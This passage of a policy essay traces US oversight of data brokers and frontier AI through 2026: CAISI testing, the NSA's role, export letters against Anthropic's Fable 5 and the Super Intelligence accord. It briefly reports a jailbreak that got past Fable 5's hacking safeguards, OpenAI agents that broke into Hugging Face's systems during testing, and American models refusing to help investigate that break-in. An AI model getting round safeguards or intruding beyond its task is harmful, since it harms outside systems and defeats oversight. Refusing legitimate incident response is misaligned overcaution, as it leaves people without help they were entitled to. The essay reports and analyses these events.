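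American users kept the app and probably gained some protection from Chinese intelligence, but they did not gain much privacy. Lin, a former technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, notes that TikTok's 2024 policy ruled out collecting precise GPS locations from American users. The new owners' policy allows it with the user's permission. Duong and Naidu (2026), in *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations*, found that the company had also started collecting data on people's interactions with AI features and with websites they open inside the app. It can still share some data with TikTok's operations abroad. Fortune (2026) reported calls for a boycott, with many users worried about a passage on immigration status at a time of aggressive federal enforcement. These users feared the US government, and rules about foreign adversaries do not address that concern.

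### The market at home

Licata argues that privacy law could not have solved the security problem, because it depends on individual choices and the danger comes from combining millions of records. This is right about laws that rely mainly on consent, but less convincing about laws that limit what companies may collect or sell, because a broker cannot sell a buyer in Shanghai data that was never collected.

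Such a law would also reduce the risk from theft. In January 2025, a month after the FTC announced its settlement with Gravy Analytics, hackers said they had stolen the company's location data and posted a sample containing millions of records. The Justice Department's rule restricts sales to foreign buyers, but it doesn't stop a foreign intelligence service from downloading leaked data for free.

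American agencies also buy this data, which is one obstacle to a stricter law. Gravy's subsidiary Venntel sold phone locations to federal immigration and law enforcement agencies, and the FTC's order exempted some national security and law enforcement uses.

States have done more about domestic sales. On January 1, 2026, California opened a website where residents can ask all registered data brokers to delete their data with one request, as Venable's *Data Brokers and Their Partners Navigate New Compliance Regimes* (2026) describes. The state has also imposed small fines on brokers that failed to register. For example, one Virginia broker paid $36,400, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*.

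Federal consumer protection has been moving the other way in at least one area. In September 2026 the FTC unanimously withdrew a Biden-era policy that applied breach notification rules to health and fitness apps, according to CyberScoop's *FTC rescinds policy requiring health apps to notify customers after a breach* (2026). The agency had amended its breach notification rule in 2024 to cover many such apps, so the effect of the withdrawal depends on whether it keeps enforcing the amended rule.

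## Frontier AI from 2023 to May 2026: voluntary testing in a standards office

Frontier AI reached ordinary consumers in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information about its products, customers, privacy safeguards and data security. It was investigating whether the company had treated users' data unfairly or deceptively, or had otherwise harmed consumers. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* (Hamilton, 2023) called this the most significant regulatory threat the young industry had faced. The public found out only because *The Washington Post* published a leaked copy (ArentFox Schiff, *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*). The FTC announced no charges against OpenAI before the Biden administration ended.

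The FTC could ask whether a chatbot leaked private data or invented damaging stories about people. But it had no power to inspect a model before release and little expertise in judging whether one could help someone make a biological weapon, and no other agency was responsible for these checks.

### A reporting duty under a defence law

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report to the Commerce Department (Federal Register, 2023). These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by automating cyberattacks. Companies had to report their training plans and how they protected their model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Companies also had to report the results of *red-team* tests,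 in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model.

Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if it learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of large computing clusters had to report them too, if a cluster could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full speed, would reach the main model threshold in

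10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 12 days.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that national defence depends on. BIS sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed quarterly reports in September. It argued in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of aircraft, tanks and cybersecurity software would need to build these models into their products, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable and safe from theft. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, contrasts this Cold War defence law with the order's concern about broad "societal harms" such as discrimination. BIS's argument was a weak reason to collect every developer's safety tests, but a stronger reason to collect tests of whether a model could help attackers.

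The choice of law also kept the answers from the public, because BIS promised to keep them confidential, as the act provides. Commerce was acting as a security agency here, more than two years before the NSA took a leading role. On consumer protection, the order only encouraged independent agencies such as the FTC to use their existing powers.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). BIS had not yet finalized its quarterly reporting requirement.

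### The AI Safety Institute's agreements

The order directed NIST, the standards office that had issued DES, to write guidelines for testing AI models. Commerce set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to do much of this work. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

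The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The institute could not delay a release, and the announcement promised feedback to the companies but no reports to the public. In late 2024, the American and British institutes published joint reports on two models, one from each company. But they were not required to publish, and customers had no right to know what the testers had found or whether the company had fixed it. The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers had worked similarly.

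In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum that divided the testing among several agencies. The text, which the American Presidency Project reproduces, assigned the work as follows:

| Agency | Main subjects | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, models acting on their own; where appropriate, privacy and discrimination | Voluntary and unclassified |
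| NSA | Whether a model could speed up offensive cyber operations | Classified |
| Energy Department | Nuclear and radiological risks | Classified and unclassified |

The institute was to be the companies' main contact in government, and had 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Other agencies had to share their results with it within 30 days. The institute would send a yearly summary of findings to other agencies and, through the national security adviser, to the president.

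In November the institute set up a taskforce, TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), to coordinate this work. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, with the NSA taking part through Defense. The FTC was not a member. The institute chaired the taskforce, so a civilian office was still in charge. The NSA had gained a say in the work, but no member could stop a company from releasing a model.

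### Model weights under export control

In its final week, the Biden administration put model weights on the dual-use list for the first time. The AI Diffusion Rule mostly dealt with exports of AI chips, but it also required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains that BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of denial. A broad exception covered users in 18 allied countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan.

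An American developer would have needed a licence to send a covered model's weights to an Indian company's data centre, and BIS would probably have refused. The Indian company could have used the model over the internet without a licence, because the weights would have stayed on the developer's servers.

The rule did not cover models with openly published weights, or closed models less powerful than the best open one. Its scope would therefore have narrowed as open models improved, much as the 2020 satellite rule removes restrictions when foreign competitors catch up.

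Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, Commerce announced that it would repeal the rule and that Jeffrey Kessler had told his staff not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites the rule's burden on American companies and the offence it gave dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier.

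In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) think the rule was easy to abandon because it measured the wrong thing. A count of training operations is simple to check, but officials had never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, so the debate shifted to trade and diplomacy. They also note that Ukraine's army uses AI models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. This is a good objection to treating computing power as a measure of danger. It is weaker against the 2023 reporting duty, because officials used the count mainly to decide which companies to question, then asked those companies directly about dangerous capabilities.

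The formal repeal took much longer. BIS sent a rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, answered a question from Senator Elizabeth Warren about the 2025 announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Pillsbury warned exporters that relying on a press release carried some risk because the government has five years to bring export cases.

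In November 2026 BIS issued a new rule on chips and remote access to them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it restored earlier licence requirements for chips. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) reports that BIS had now formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. The control on weights had remained in the regulations for 22 months and was never enforced. Commerce did not write the replacement, which BIS (2026) described as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

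### The institute becomes CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST, remained the companies' main contact in government and continued voluntary testing. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July, gave it seventeen tasks.

NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, lists example projects that include evaluating models' capabilities in cyber operations, chemistry and biology, comparing American and foreign AI, and measuring "foreign political bias" in models. It also mentions close partnerships with the intelligence community. The 2024 memorandum had called for the institute to consider privacy, discrimination and the use of models to harass or impersonate people. None of these appears among the example projects, although CAISI did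 plan to study how well AI systems work for real users. Consumer concerns, already a small part of the institute's work, became a smaller part as its security work grew.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

CAISI depended on companies' cooperation. The Pentagon had more leverage because it was a customer. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, after talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the company would be designated a supply chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that might let a foreign adversary sabotage government systems.

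The Pentagon relied on two laws with different routes of appeal, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's directive and one of the designations. She found that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts, but other agencies could keep using its models.

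Anthropic got its first ruling within weeks, whereas DJI waited years for a court to look closely at the Pentagon's evidence. Officials' public attacks on Anthropic helped by giving the judge something to examine. The dispute was about what a buyer could do with a product, and the public could use Anthropic's models throughout.

### Mythos and the agreements of May 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software and could often write working exploits for them. The company limited access to several dozen organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

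No federal rule required this caution. Trump had revoked the reporting duty, Commerce was not enforcing the control on weights, and the testing agreements were voluntary. Anthropic discussed the model with officials, but the company itself decided who could use one of the most powerful hacking tools yet built. Another developer could have decided differently, which was a good reason for the government to want a larger role.

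In May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but had published few. Its best-known public report, from September 2025, covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone could download and test without an agreement. By then NIST counted more than ten agencies in the TRAINS taskforce. The arrangement was still voluntary and run by a civilian office in June, when Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA a leading role.

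### What the FTC was doing

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review its earlier AI investigations and orders, and to seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December the agency set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool. The earlier commissioners had objected that users could generate fake customer reviews with it. The new commissioners replied that Rytr had not written any deceptive reviews itself and had no reason to know that its users would. That is a reasonable limit on liability for a tool with honest uses, but it makes the FTC less likely to act against an AI product because of what it can do.

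On January 27, 2026, Chris Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among its planned rules, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. He was talking about rulemaking, and the agency has continued to bring cases. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes several:

- **Air AI** allegedly misled small businesses about how much they would earn with its software. The proposed order includes an $18 million judgment.
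- **Workado** sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. It advertised training on a broad range of material, but the FTC said the tool had learned mainly from academic writing.
- **"Active Listening"** was an advertising service that supposedly used AI to target people based on conversations near their devices. The FTC said it merely resold email lists. A media company and two partners agreed to pay $930,000 in total.

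None of these companies develops frontier models, and the FTC could have brought much the same cases over ordinary software. On July 1, 2026, the agency proposed a policy statement that is more relevant to the large developers. It warned that a company could be deceiving users if it steers a model's answers towards undisclosed goals at the expense of accuracy. Mistakes alone would not necessarily break the law, and a company could protect itself with a clear disclosure, though not one buried in its terms of service.

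Through the statement, the administration was also using consumer protection law to limit what states could require of AI companies. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that Trump had signed an order in December 2025 to counter state AI laws. That order asked the FTC to explain when federal law against deception overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

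The FTC took its main step on protecting children in September 2025, before Mufarrige's remark, when it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and limited harm to minors. The orders were part of a study, so the companies had to answer but did not have to change their products. State officials have made stronger threats. In August 2025 a bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would use their powers to protect children from chatbots, according to National Law Review's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* (2026). Meanwhile, the Justice Department has a taskforce for challenging state AI laws.

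Security agencies did not displace the FTC. They never took over a case about chatbots, privacy or false advertising, and the FTC had never tested models for dangerous capabilities. Federal consumer oversight of frontier AI was limited in 2023 and continued separately. It later narrowed because the White House wanted to help American AI companies grow, and it would probably have narrowed even if the NSA had stayed out. The closest thing to displacement was inside NIST, where a small office meant to cover both privacy and cyberattacks came to concentrate on cyberattacks.

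## Frontier AI since June 2026: NSA benchmarks and an export order

In June 2026 the Trump administration gave security officials two new kinds of influence over frontier AI. On June 2 an executive order invited developers to voluntarily let the government examine their most capable models before release, and made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models qualified. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, under export control law, to cut off foreigners' access to two of its models.

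### What Executive Order 14409 says

Much of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), deals with protecting government networks, hospitals, banks and utilities against hackers who use AI. Section 3 deals with the models themselves. It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to set up a review system. The order required them only to consult the Commerce Department, whose testing centre, CAISI, had led this work until then.

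| Part of section 3 | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Classified benchmark | Agencies secretly measure models' hacking ability and set a threshold for a "covered frontier model" | How much developers learn about the results |
| Determination | The NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold, after consulting CISA and White House officials | How a developer could contest the decision |
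| Government access | Developers may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days | What happens if the tests go badly |
| Trusted partners | The government and the developer together choose who gets early access | How they choose |
| No mandatory licence | Section 3 does not authorise a licensing or approval requirement for new models | Whether officials may use other powers |

The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. If a developer wants banks and power companies to start using a model on September 1, the government's access could begin on August 2. The public would get the model later, on a date the order does not set.

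The threshold is based only on hacking ability. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking, even though CAISI was already testing for biological risks.

Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* overstates the last clause by describing it as prohibiting a mandatory licence. The clause says only that section 3 does not authorise one. Another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including Commerce's power to send is-informed letters.

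The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary system could miss a dangerous model if a major developer does not take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. It also warns that a government store of sensitive details about these models could attract attackers.

The order does not mention the FTC. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for hacking, which may help some consumers, but it imposes no requirements on companies whose chatbots mislead customers or leak their data.

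### The May draft and the pause at CAISI

Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on May 21 but rejected it hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. According to the lobbying firm BGR, the draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The final order also names the secretary of commerce in the consultation process, while the draft went directly to the director of NIST. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought the versions were otherwise much the same and that companies still had reason to fear the voluntary system would become mandatory.

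A week after the signing, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's article on the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, says that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those who gave the instruction. Officials were increasingly worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some of their colleagues complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

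Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside it and publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd pointed out that CAISI's public reports had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

CAISI continued to publish some work, including later assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, and guidance on responding to AI incidents. But none of the later entries in NIST's list of CAISI publications is clearly a review of an American company's model. The immediate loss was modest because CAISI had published little about American models since 2024, but the pause came just as those models were becoming much better at hacking.

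### The letter of June 12

In the week of that report, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model related to its Mythos models, with safeguards meant to block hacking requests. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a *jailbreak*, a way around the safeguards. Their findings reached the government and led to the export order, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Amazon had raised its concerns with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing (Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026)).

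On June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. The rule applied in every country, including the United States, and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a section of the 2018 export control law that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

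The letter did not tell Anthropic to shut the models down for Americans, but it took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone that evening. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed a Brazilian student in Ohio, who counts as a foreign person, and cut off an American tourist in Brazil. Email addresses and payment cards do not establish nationality either. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5, Defense One reports.

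In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5, but he did not mention similar exemptions for Fable 5. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI had received no export order, and it released the models publicly in July.

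Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days (Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic began gradually restoring access to Fable 5 and said that Mythos 5 was cleared for American organisations. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

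### The legal doubts

Export controls can apply to a model only if the law covers it. The 2018 law defines *technology* as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not name that item. The Diffusion Rule had covered model weights, but Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) suggests that a model's answers might count as technology if they help someone develop hacking tools that are already controlled. On that theory, a working exploit might need a licence, but answers unrelated to hacking would not. The letter, however, restricted all use of the models. To defend such a broad restriction, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

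It is also doubtful that remote use of a model counts as an export. When a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer crosses the border. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. This evidence is not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers that agencies already claim.

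Commerce's best reply is probably that a competitor can train its own model on another model's answers, a technique called *distillation*. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities this way. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that programmers can sometimes work out an ordinary program's source code from its machine-readable version, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Distillation also takes far more questions than an ordinary customer asks, so it would justify limits on heavy use more easily than a ban on every foreign user.

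The letter's worldwide reach is the hardest part to defend under the regulation on military intelligence, which applies to named countries. Commerce used the regulation to restrict users in Canada and Britain without explaining which military intelligence uses it feared. A Chinese agent could open an account from London, but could also open one from Chicago using an American's name. The law on emerging technologies is a better basis for a worldwide rule because it is not tied to military intelligence in particular countries. Commerce would still have to show that the models are technology and that using them is an export.

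Just Security notes that is-informed letters had typically concerned sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also calls this use of the law unprecedented.

Anthropic could also have argued that Fable fell under the export rules' exemption for software that is already widely available, a defence that Harvard Law Review considers plausible. This defence is in tension with the claim that customers never receive the model, because Anthropic had made access to Fable widely available but had not released the software.

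Other legal routes had problems too. The Treasury's sanctions powers already reach some cloud services, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Diffusion Rule was still in effect, according to the GAO, but its control on model weights would not have helped Commerce much, since the weights were not leaving Anthropic's servers.

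### The government's case

Sacks, who no longer ran AI policy at the White House, gave a fuller public defence than Commerce did. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could produce something like a working cyber weapon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, he said, and reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort when it refused.

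Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the method amounted to asking Fable to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic distinguished this from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours looking for one and had not found it.

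Outsiders cannot tell who was right because neither side published Amazon's report. Anthropic had a commercial reason to understate the problem, and the government let Fable return after 18 days without explaining what had changed. If Anthropic had repaired a serious flaw, the letter may have worked; otherwise, the danger was probably smaller than Sacks suggested.

At a House hearing in July, Kessler said that Commerce had acted on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). The pause at CAISI therefore matters more, because the office whose work supposedly supported the order was no longer free to publish its reviews. Other departments had not reviewed the letter either, and Kessler said their review was not required.

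Kessler also said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's process. That process was supposed to be voluntary, and the executive order itself created no licence, but companies were less free to refuse once they knew that refusing might bring an export order.

Some people suspected the administration was singling out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The government reportedly planned no similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. In the separate case over the Pentagon's blacklisting, a judge called the evidence for that decision "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026)). But officials also asked OpenAI to hold back its new models, which suggests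 they were worried about more than one company.

Anthropic complained that the letter followed no clear process, but it did not object to the government having such a power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that officials should be able to block a model that outside testers found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favouritism.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

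Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued that Commerce had gone beyond what the export control law allows. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction.

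Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Because the case ended before a court tested Commerce's legal claim, Commerce can make it again. Similarly, the government rewrote its encryption rules before a larger panel of judges could hear Daniel Bernstein's case.

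### The unpublished framework

White House officials finished the voluntary review system by the August 1 deadline and briefed companies on August 4, but did not publish it. The news site Semafor pointed out that developers who were not invited would find it hard to decide whether to take part.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes the framework based on other reports and people familiar with the process. It covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but apparently defines neither term clearly. Companies submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the company's own employees have limited access to it.

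That last condition goes further than the executive order, which does not cover how developers use their own models. The condition makes sense because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company can use it. In July, OpenAI agents that were testing an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But a developer that submits a model only when it is nearly ready to launch may already have been using it for months.

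The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The best-known ones come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA, and CAISI can test them once they are public. The gap matters more for American developers. Early review would be most useful for open-weight models, because a developer can turn off a closed model that proves dangerous, as Anthropic did with Fable, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

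The exemption also suits the administration's wider aims. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* reports that on the day of the briefing Cairncross said he wanted American open models to become the world's first choice. He argued that formal regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was finished and would harm the industry. His concern about speed is reasonable, but the order had already set up rules that companies were expected to follow, and publishing them would not have made them slower to change.

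Critics disagreed about what was wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger AI rules, said that a rulebook only companies could read would not protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, feared a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, said that oversight should belong to a civilian agency. She co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would create a civilian-led federal system.

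### The NSA as tester and customer

Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry conference, "We want access to all the models." Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a model through a service the company controls, running a version inside a government system, or obtaining one for security testing of classified networks. Kosiba did not say which companies were taking part.

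The NSA was already using a Mythos model experimentally, according to *The New York Times*, to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Three days after signing the executive order, Trump had told national security agencies in a memorandum, NSPM-11, to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

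The NSA decides whether a model is a dangerous hacking tool and also wants to use it as one, much like the officials who certify spyware. Its experience as a user should improve its tests, but the agency may also find a flaw it would rather exploit than report. The executive order partly addresses this by creating a Treasury-led clearinghouse to help companies find and repair software flaws, but it does not specify when the NSA must share what a model finds.

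Five Democratic senators raised broader objections on August 3. In a letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), they asked nine questions, including what legal authority the government had, what standards it used to restrict a model and how a company could appeal. They accepted that the June order might have responded to a real danger, but argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers and allies towards Chinese models, and that Congress should write a public process into law.

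As evidence, the senators noted that the share price of one Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the shutdown, but this is weak evidence because AI shares rise for many reasons. Their better example was Hugging Face, which had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because American models refused to help. Companies' own safeguards caused those refusals, but the senators feared that an unclear government process would make companies even more cautious.

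### The September accord

On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

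Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks in the accord:

1. Companies monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and try to prevent unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
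4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole process and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The accord is broader than the executive order because it covers biological and chemical risks and the model's own behaviour. It is also published. But it creates no legal requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. According to its text, the measures might eventually become law.

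On December 3 the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31 (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Standards for internal controls and board reviews are due in January 2027 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

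The FTC's 2016 order against the router maker ASUS also required independent audits, but for twenty years and with legal penalties for violations. A company that ignores the accord breaks no specific rule, though the FTC might be able to treat a broken promise about safety audits as deception if customers had relied on the promise.

### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI's independence had been in question since the spring. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, then replaced him with Chris Fall before Burns had finished the hiring process (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Around the same time, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

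In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to those two men. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). By then the centre had no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

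There is a reasonable case for moving the centre's staff closer to the White House, which was making the main decisions about frontier AI and needed the government's best testers nearby. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the centre kept testing models but its evaluations seemed to have little influence, partly because neither the government nor the companies had any legal duty to act on them. The move could give the staff's findings more weight, but it could also make it harder for them to report something the White House does not want to hear. An informal arrangement also gives Congress little to examine.

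### Transfer, veto or White House control

On October 4 Trump put Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the FTC chairman in charge of the new AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Clayton also became the administration's AI "czar". One of the task force's jobs was to settle fierce disagreements inside the Cabinet, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). It adopted a charter later that month (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

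The FTC's chairman therefore has a say in frontier AI policy, which the agency lacked in 2024 when it was left out of the testing taskforce. But the FTC has only kept its existing legal powers and gained no new ones over models.

| Decision | May 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing unreleased models | CAISI and partner agencies, by agreement | CAISSI, the NSA and other agencies, by agreement |
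| Deciding which models need special review | CAISI and developers | The NSA's director, if the developer takes part |
| Publishing the government's findings | CAISI | CAISSI, within limits set by White House officials |
| Stopping foreigners from using a model | No agency had tried | Commerce, through an export letter of doubtful legality |
| Acting on deception and privacy | FTC | FTC |

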